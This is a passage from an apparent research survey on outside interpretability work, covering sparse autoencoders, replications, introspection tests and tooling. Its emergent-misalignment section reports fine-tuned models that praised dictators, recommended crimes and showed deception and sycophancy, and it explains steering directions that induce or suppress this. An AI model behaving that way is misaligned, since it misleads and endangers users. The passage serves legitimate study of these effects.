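The first term is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the amounts in c, multiplied by a constant α that the researchers choose. Suppose α is 0.1. If three items, each in the amount 1, rebuild x perfectly, the loss is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. If a single item in the amount 1 rebuilds x with a squared error of 0.15, the loss is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, so training pushes toward the shorter, slightly less accurate description. Each training run took less than an hour on one Nvidia A40 GPU.

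There were too many items to judge by hand, so the researchers automated the scoring. GPT-4 read passages that activated an item and wrote a description, which GPT-3.5 used to predict how active the item would be in other passages. The item's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Dictionary items scored far better than neurons or directions from standard statistical methods in the early layers, but hardly better in the last one. Their scores were still not high. The first five items in one dictionary ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for an item that GPT-4 linked to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names.

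The causal tests are more persuasive. One feature was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability of "s" as the next token, as in "let's". In sentences where Alice gives a snack to Bob, the researchers could change the model's prediction of who receives it with fewer edits than a standard statistical method needed.

The dictionaries also lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the rebuilt versions, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. Changing α gave a smooth trade-off between accuracy and brevity, and no point stood out as the natural one. The researchers took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct dictionary.

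Anthropic was developing the same method in parallel. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) dates Anthropic's first paper on it, *Towards monosemanticity*, to October 2023, a month after the outsiders' paper, and Anthropic's follow-up on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet to May 2024. Barez and colleagues cite the outsiders' paper and the Claude study together as the work that brought sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. Only Anthropic could have run the Claude study, because Claude is a closed model, but the basic demonstration needed only a small open-weight model and an hour of GPU time. Later tests found weaknesses in sparse autoencoders, but the method became one of the field's standard tools.

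### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment from a model's behaviour and looked at its activations only later. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's finished model GPT-4o. MATS lists one of the eight, Daniel Tan, as a fellow in its winter 2025 cohort, which ran for ten weeks with about 80 fellows and 40 mentors.

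*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the experiment by Betley and colleagues. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Most of this behaviour disappeared when they presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code must have made the difference.

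The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate of how often it misbehaved. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish did not count.

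Because GPT-4o is a closed model, Betley and colleagues could see how its answers changed but not what had changed inside it. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in smaller open-weight models, whose internals they could examine. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. They could produce the effect without retraining the whole model, by training only a rank-1 adapter, a tiny add-on that can push activations along only one direction where it is attached.

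If one direction can cause the behaviour, models trained on different bad advice may all use the same one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found evidence for this by identifying similar directions in separately trained models and showing that moving activations along them changed the models' behaviour.

Such experiments need little computing power. Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, slightly fewer than training for one pass through the Othello games. The weights take up about 28 gigabytes of memory, so they fit on one large GPU.

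In 2026 several groups tested the idea of a shared direction, and Nadaf, an independent researcher, ran the most thorough test. Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with an instruction that made the speaker dangerously reckless and once with one that made the speaker careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in their activations came from how the model represented the speaker. In four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, these differences lay largely along the same few directions, which existed before any harmful training.

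Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This suggests that narrow training strengthens a bad character already present in the model.

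This account has two problems. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked the harmful lesson itself and not just its spread. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original experiment's striking contrast. Models trained on the insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the same code with the educational framing gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

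Other studies broadly support the idea that the models share something. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three harmful fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three of the five most important attention heads were in the same positions in all three, and activations from one fine-tune could partly replace those in another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations on a test question before the harmful training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

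The effect also appears in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the model's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. A steering vector for honesty, taken from the model before this training, cut that share by about half, to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls it considerably more brittle than earlier papers implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was mostly an artefact of how long the training answers were. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

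The measurements are also weaker than they look. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies still use Betley's scoring method with a few dozen questions or fewer, and that the measured rates of misalignment change with the questions, the grading model and the cut-offs. The team, from ETH Zurich, built a larger test with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, and used it across eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, so the harmful answers cause it. But models with the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a single direction explains everything.

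Domingues and colleagues list three rival explanations: a latent bad character, the intent that the training data imply, and properties of the training process. They consider the question open because a different mix of models and data supports each one. The basic finding of Betley and colleagues has therefore held up better than any explanation for it.

### The sentences that change an answer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at length. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan of Duke University, Uzay Macar of Aiphabet and colleagues studied which sentences in this working affect the answer. Bogdan and Macar did the work in the MATS programme. Nanda was their main supervisor, and Arthur Conmy, also a senior author, proposed the central method.

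The simplest approach is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. This tends to give the credit to calculations, even when an earlier decision had made the calculation inevitable. Bogdan and Macar instead went back to the start of a sentence, let the model write a different one, and let it carry on to an answer. They did this 100 times for each sentence and kept only the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the old one. They then compared the answers:

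importance = Σ p(A) log(p(A)/q(A))

Here p(A) is the share of runs without the original sentence that end in answer A, q(A) is the share of runs with it that do, and the sum is over all answers. The importance is zero if the sentence doesn't change these shares. If the model answers "20" in 80% of runs and "19" in 20% without the sentence, and the shares are 10% and 90% with it, the importance is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 in natural logarithms.

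The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers picked ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, so the method needs almost 290,000 continuations. These take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or at least two days on one GPU. That is nearly 100 times as much computation as one pass through the Othello games, but a student with access to a university cluster could still run it.

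In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first headed for 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 110 in binary and the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal, which gives 419,430, and this led it to the correct answer. Resampling shows a big jump in accuracy at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer there shows no jump, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

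Across the 20 solutions, too, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Bogdan and Macar looked inside the model for further support and found that certain attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often the same ones that planned or expressed doubt. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much each later sentence changed.

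These methods agree only modestly, though Bogdan and colleagues present their agreement as a strength. The attention a sentence received correlated at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling runs. For blocked attention, the correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences close together. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets, and blocking attention creates conditions that did not occur in the model's training. The resampling result is more convincing because it avoids both problems.

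Bogdan and colleagues called their work preliminary, and it covers only 20 solutions to mathematics problems, all by one model. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), a mechanistic study of reasoning operations, cites the work, but the citation doesn't show that the results replicate.

### What the five have in common

All five groups chose a problem small enough to experiment on repeatedly. The experiments took between minutes and days on one GPU. Except for GPT-4o, the researchers had trained all the models themselves or could download them. They also went beyond correlations by changing something specific, such as a wave in the addition network or a sentence in a chain of reasoning, and observing the effect. Public models and datasets made it quick to correct earlier work. Others overturned the Othello team's claim about nonlinearity using the model the team had released, and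 Nadaf could test emergent misalignment with training data and models that earlier teams had published.

Outsiders led the work in all five cases, but several of the discoveries would probably not have happened without the labs. Anthropic trained Nanda and supplied the theory behind the work on sparse autoencoders, and OpenAI built the model in which Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment.

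These five discoveries cannot show how often outside projects succeed. They are known because they worked and other people took them up, and the list would look the same whether outsiders had attempted 50 projects or 5,000. The five are also not independent of each other, since Nanda was an author of papers in at least three of the cases.

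## Replications and negative results

The best evidence of how well outsiders check the field's claims comes from work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By early 2025, labs and outsiders had spent more than a year improving the method, and Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of trained SAEs. In January and February 2025, four teams led from universities and the non-profit EleutherAI published controlled tests of the method.

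Such tests are hard to design because nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so an SAE's dictionary can't be checked against a correct list. Each team instead looked for a comparison in which the SAE should do well if its dictionary items were the model's real concepts.

### Usefulness against simpler methods

An ordinary linear probe has to learn a direction across thousands of activations, and with few examples it can easily fit a coincidence in the data. A probe that picks from ready-made concepts should need fewer examples and make fewer such mistakes, if those concepts are real.

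In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoders' dictionary items with five standard classifiers trained on raw activations. The work was done at MIT and in the MATS programme, with Neel Nanda as senior author. They ran texts from 113 yes-or-no tasks through Google's Gemma-2-9B, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained the dictionary probe on the 16 or 128 items whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

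To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who trains every classifier, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. SAEs would have passed this test if adding SAE probes to the options had improved the results on new data. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance with scarce or unbalanced data either. When some training labels were wrong, or the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples, SAE probes did worse on average than plain logistic regression.

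For example, one item scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it responded to the English words rather than the concept.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues could not repeat the experiment because they had no access to the dataset, but they found a likely explanation. Anthropic's probes used each SAE feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a sensible way to use the whole text, so more than half of those wins had depended on a weak baseline.

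The study does not show that the method fails, because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help only a little with probing. They also found one item that detected wrong labels in a widely used grammar dataset. It did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, though logistic regression could find such errors too. Another defence is to accept the result and make a narrower claim. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and others titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". The 113 tasks cannot settle whether sparse autoencoders help discover unknown concepts, because each task started from a concept that somebody had already labelled.

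A good dictionary should also let researchers control a model. Turning up the item for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, should make the model bring up the bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with a range of alternatives on two Gemma models, using two layers of each and 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the labels of existing SAE items on the website Neuronpedia, so there was an item for every concept. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

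score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A model that talks about the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero. The Stanford-led team also tested how well each method detects a concept in text.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
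| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE item, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE item, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

SAEs did not come close to prompting or beat even an ordinary steering vector, which is the difference between two averages. The team had an interest in ReFT-r1 doing well, but SAEs also performed worse than methods in which the team had no stake.

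Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, which a language model had written. If a label is wrong, the test checks an item for the wrong concept. Using labelled examples to choose items instead closed most of the gap in the detection test but did not improve steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) at the Technical University of Denmark followed up the problem of labels. They relabelled Gemma Scope items using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, so that an item active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum. For several forums, these items got steering scores about as high as the LoRA scores in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. A random sample of 100 items with the old labels scored about as badly as before, which replicated the original result.

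However, the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because the LoRA scores come from the old concepts and the new ones seem to be easier, since prompting also improved on them. Keeping only the best matches also favours SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen write that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all items, but Wu and colleagues report that they chose it separately for each concept. The reply does show that some items steer a model well and that poor labels can hide them. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, useful in research and less so in products.

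Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025, so even researchers with the resources to use the method well had doubts about it.

### One dictionary or many

An SAE starts training with random weights. If a model has a single real set of concepts, SAEs with different starting weights should all find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this at EleutherAI in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same text in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed.

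Each SAE had 32,768 items, and each item had two directions, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations. An algorithm paired every item in one SAE with a partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted an item as shared if both directions gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means two directions are identical.

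The small model's SAEs shared 42% of their features, and larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%, which is too little overlap to support the idea of one real set of features. Even with nine SAEs of the small model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single SAE therefore misses many concepts that a person would recognise.

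This weakens a hope that Paulo and Belrose quote from earlier work at Anthropic, that researchers might list every concept in a model and then verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Finding no item for deception in one dictionary proves little if another starting point might have produced one.

The overlap between SAEs depends partly on their design. Earlier studies had found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their items. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older design used in those studies is more stable than the newer TopK design, which allows only a fixed number of active items at a time. Longer training also increased the overlap, while bigger dictionaries reduced it. The exact percentages therefore reflect TopK as much as SAEs in general. Reproducibility is still a problem, however, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that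 an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible items.

Paulo and Belrose also cast doubt on an encouraging result from another team, which had matched features between SAEs from neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, which probably explains much of the match.

Researchers can use artificial data to test SAEs against a known set of correct directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built lists of 100 numbers by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200. They trained four designs of SAE to recover the set. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only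 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. TopK found 43%, and it found 99.9% when all directions were equally common. TopK did best here despite being less stable in the seed test, so stability alone is a poor guide to which SAE to trust.

### What the scores measure

Researchers usually judge dictionary items by automatic description scores, as Cunningham and colleagues did. In one common version, a language model is given a description and passages with certain words marked, and it predicts whether the marks are in the right places. A high score shows that the description fits the item, and in many papers researchers had treated it as a sign that the SAE had found something the model under study had learned.

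In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol tested whether automated interpretability scores measure learned concepts. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of a similar size, and trained SAEs on the results. The scores should have collapsed if they measured learned concepts, but they did not distinguish the random models from trained ones. In a further control, the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that there was nothing consistent to describe.

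The noise control scored near chance, as expected, but for the largest model, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped. A random network can score well because it still processes the same word in roughly the same way each time. An SAE can then find features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each item. In trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, whereas in random networks they responded to only one or a few. The SAEs had found something real in the trained models that the score did not capture. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title places the fault in the scores rather than the method, which fits the evidence better.

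Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a trained model while leaving parts of the SAEs random. If training an SAE discovers the right directions, one with random directions should do much worse. On Gemma-2-2B, the partly random SAEs' scores were only slightly different from those of fully trained ones, at 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

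The result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because the baseline that matched the trained SAEs on description scores was only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37°. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per token at that point, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, so the baseline could still learn a lot by turning 37° towards something useful. The result is still strong evidence that the usual scores cannot distinguish a well-trained SAE from a mediocre one.

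### A closed-model finding on open models

Outsiders can check a lab's finding about a closed model's internals only by looking for the same effect in open-weight models. Several groups have done this for a claim about introspection. Lindsey at Anthropic first reported the experiment in 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it. The experimenter adds a steering vector for a concept, such as text in all capitals, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered yes and named the concept, and some other models did so less often.

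In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this at Charles University on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They applied the steering vector only while the model processed an earlier exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance, and removed it before asking the question. The model therefore could not detect the injection from odd text in its own output and had to use traces left in its stored activations.

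When the researchers asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. A team that stopped there would have reported a failed replication. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might gain access to its earlier states and included the summary of Anthropic's study. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The logit lens showed that the signal was strong around layer 60 of 64 and that the last few layers suppressed it.

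In the controls, answers to simple factual questions barely changed, and injecting random noise in place of a concept had almost no effect. But on questions that people and models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injecting a concept shifted the answer by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under some prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the question about injection, so some of the "yes" answers may reflect general confusion.

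Better evidence comes from a test in which the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best of 24 prompts, its choices contained 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It almost always identified "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread".

The prompt's effect is hard to explain. The highest detection accuracy, 84%, came from a vaguely worded question with meaningless filler text. The explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a larger Qwen model, however, it worked even better than on the first model.

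Other groups have reproduced the basic effect but disagree about its meaning. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that models notice that something is unusual but cannot reliably tell what it is, and often guess common words. This may be compatible with the result from Charles University, since picking from a list of nine is easier than naming a concept unaided. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect injections, and it detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds that the model named the right concept 71.2% of the time, and takes this as a sign that models have more of the ability than they normally show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that such training may create the ability, which seems the safer reading.

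### Three scientific standards

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes. It should also be predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in conditions they have not tried.

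The running example is a translation model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el". Suppose a neuron is active whenever it does this. If every doctor in the training sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no test on similar sentences can tell which. If it stands for "doctor", the model is biased. A sentence with a female doctor would be a better test, because the two readings make different predictions about it.

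Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards. One is concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

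No family meets all three standards. The team rated the families by judgement, without a scoring procedure, and some ratings are debatable. Falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods, and researchers have tested several clear claims about SAEs and found them false, so the "maybe" for SAEs looks too low. The "yes" for probing could also mislead, because a probe can give the same wrong impression every time.

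The "no" for the reproducibility of SAEs is well founded, but Lee and colleagues misdescribe part of the evidence. They cite Paulo and Belrose as showing that what an SAE learns depends on its training data, but that study kept the data fixed and varied only the random seed. A study by Kissane and others is a better example of dependence on data. It found that a direction for refusing requests, identified in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

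### Cheap to run, weakly rewarded

Checks like these cost little by the standards of AI research. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment for most forums within a day on a single H100 node, and developed it on a consumer graphics card. *AxBench* used 72,000 training examples per layer, which a commercial model could generate for less than $5. Replication is also getting easier for beginners. The survey by Barez and colleagues comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers.

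Costs were low partly because *AxBench*, the probing study and the Danish reply all used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs built by Nanda's team at DeepMind, instead of training their own. The researchers also knew the people whose work they were testing, and Wu and colleagues thank Nanda for advice on choosing SAE items. This contact probably made the tests fairer to the method, but they were not fully independent. When a lab keeps its data private, as Anthropic did with its probing dataset, outsiders can only guess why their results differ from the lab's.

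Evidence on which kinds of research are rewarded is indirect. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explaining AI models, from the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classed 77% as proposing a new method and 17% as proposing a new way to evaluate methods. The team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They give no figure for replications, and one paper can make several kinds of contribution. *AxBench*, for instance, introduced a new method alongside its tests of old ones, which may help a mainly critical paper get past reviewers.

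Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 53% chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. If users choose methods this way, a negative result may do little to reduce the use of a popular method, which gives people less reason to produce negative results.

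In early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, and found this surprising. A year later Korznikov and colleagues cited ten papers on the limitations of SAEs, including the seed test by Paulo and Belrose, which ICLR accepted for 2026. Researchers can evidently build a reputation by showing that a famous method has problems. They probably get much less credit for confirming a result, or for repeating the experiments in a paper that few people have read.

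### From small models to large ones

The SAE tests used models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that frontier labs sell. How much a failure in a small model matters depends on the claim. A single counterexample in a model of any size refutes the claim that high description scores always indicate learned concepts. But for the claim that SAEs are useful for frontier models, small models can only provide a trend to extrapolate.

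The trends so far give little support to the idea that SAEs only need bigger models to work well. In steering, prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored about 0.16 on both. Seed stability was lower on Llama 3 8B than on the small Pythia model, but the Llama dictionary was also four times as large, and larger dictionaries reduce stability on their own.

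Small models can also make a method look better than it is. In the Bristol study, description scores separated trained from random networks fairly well at 70 million parameters, but less well in larger models. Anthropic had found a clear separation in 2023 using a one-layer network.

Failure in a small model is weak evidence against a claim about what models can do, because the ability may appear only with more scale, different training or a better prompt. The Qwen model, for example, seemed unable to detect injections until the researchers changed the prompt. Success in an open model is more informative because it shows that the effect is not unique to Claude, though Claude may produce it differently.

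## Shared software and public forums

The groups that tested sparse autoencoders worked fast partly because other people had already written much of the code they needed. PyTorch, the programming library that runs most open models, normally discards a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Interpretability libraries let a researcher keep the activations and change them. With one, a newcomer who can program a little can run a first experiment within a day.

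### One experiment in a few lines

The pseudocode below performs activation patching on the two cabinet sentences. It resembles code for NNsight, a library from David Bau's group at Northeastern University.

```
model = load("pythia-1b")

with run(model, "The keys to the cabinet"):
    saved = layer[8].output[position 1]     # activations at "keys"

with run(model, "The key to the cabinet"):
    layer[8].output[position 1] = saved     # overwrite those at "key"
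    scores = model.output[last position]

print(scores["is"] - scores["are"])
```

The first block stores the activations at "keys" (position 1, counting from zero) in one middle layer. The second block runs the singular sentence, overwrites the activations at "key" and keeps the model's scores for the next word. Each score is the logarithm of a word's probability plus the same constant for every word, so the last line prints the logarithm of P(is)/P(are), which is G in the sufficiency formula. Running the code without the overwriting line gives the starting value. If patching lowers that value a lot, the activations at that point carried the subject's number, and a loop over all 16 layers shows which layers carry this information. The two sentences must line up token by token so that position 1 refers to corresponding words.

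Plain PyTorch can do the same with a hook, a function that the researcher attaches to a layer and PyTorch calls whenever the layer runs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives code for another intervention written both ways. It sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which makes the model continue "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The hook version takes six lines and the NNsight version three. Avoiding mistakes matters more than saving three lines, since a hook left in place by mistake will alter every later run.

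### Rebuilding a model or attaching to it

Neel Nanda originally developed TransformerLens, one of the main libraries for researchers outside the labs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) calls it a key practical tool for interpretability experiments. Its early documentation said it was easy to get started with a small model in an online notebook, "even if you don't work at an industry org with real infrastructure". The documentation also credited the core features to Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool.

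For versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens, contributors rebuilt each model in the library's own code and loaded the original weights into it. Every model then had the same named access points, so code written for GPT-2 also worked on Llama. Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, wrote in an update on the funding site Manifund that version 2 supported 200 models. But adding each new design took a lot of work, and any small difference from the original could cause errors. The all-purpose code was also hard to read, and TransformerLens' *Getting Started* recommended that beginners start with a simpler copy of GPT-2.

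NNsight leaves the model unchanged. Code inside a "with" block describes what to do during the run. The library records each read and overwrite as a step in a graph, joins this graph to the model's own computation, and returns only the values that the researcher asked to save. The joined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't use a value from layer 10 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. The recorded graph is a small file, so a researcher can also send an experiment to a remote computer that holds a larger model.

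pyvene, from Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, attaches to existing PyTorch models too. Its users write an intervention as a set of options, such as which layer and which neurons to change. They can save these settings and share them, so another team can repeat exactly the same intervention.

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a problem with attaching to existing models. The company Hugging Face distributes most open-weight models along with code to run them, and that code names the same parts differently in different models. Updates can also change what the code returns. After one update, layers in Qwen and Llama models returned their activations directly instead of inside a container, and many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message. Code that read "item 0" of a layer's output had previously got the activations for every text in a batch, but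 after the update it got only those for the first text.

Clément Dumas, a MATS fellow based in Paris, wrote nnterp to fix this. It is built on NNsight and gives the parts of a model standard names. Whenever someone loads a model, it runs a few tests, such as checking that attention weights add up to 1 and that an intervention changes the output. The tests caught the Hugging Face problem on its first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may get through.

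The two designs have since converged. Jonah Larson, a software engineer, took over from Meyer in February 2026. That April, Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library would wrap the Hugging Face version of a model instead of rebuilding it. Support grew to 48 model architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson wants to close the gap between the models the library supports and those people want to study.

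Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading, for example by centring some of them around zero. These adjustments make activations easier to analyse and leave the model's predictions unchanged, but they change the activations themselves. According to the library's migration guide, version 3 makes the adjustments only on request. A student who repeats an old experiment with the new defaults could therefore get different activations from the same model and sentence.

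Speed is rarely a reason to prefer one library over another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who have their own library to promote, timed four libraries before the redesign. Patching 32 sentences in Llama 3.1 8B took about a third of a second in each. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load that model, against 6 or less for the others, probably because it had to convert the weights. The researchers describe patching times as comparable on all three models they tried, though on GPT2-XL TransformerLens took 0.21 seconds and the rest 0.07. They still advise choosing a library for its features and ease of use, which is reasonable given these results.

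A bigger worry is that interpretability libraries can produce wrong outputs. In August 2026, Johnny Lin released interp-engine, a fast library with 34 standard access points (Lin 2026, *Introducing*). His team compared its outputs with those of other interpretability libraries on more than 50 models and found several wrong outputs in the others. Repeating a surprising result in a second library is therefore an easy and sensible check, but few papers mention doing it.

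Such checks will matter more as AI models write more of the software. A hobbyist can now write a library alone, but users still need a reason to trust its results. According to its page, Claude Opus wrote the first version of IRTK, a library with over 170 analysis modules, from loose instructions, and results may vary. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the code connecting TransformerLens to a new model design, though contributors' drafts must pass a comparison with the original model's outputs. Lin also used AI assistance.

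### Browsing a model in a web page

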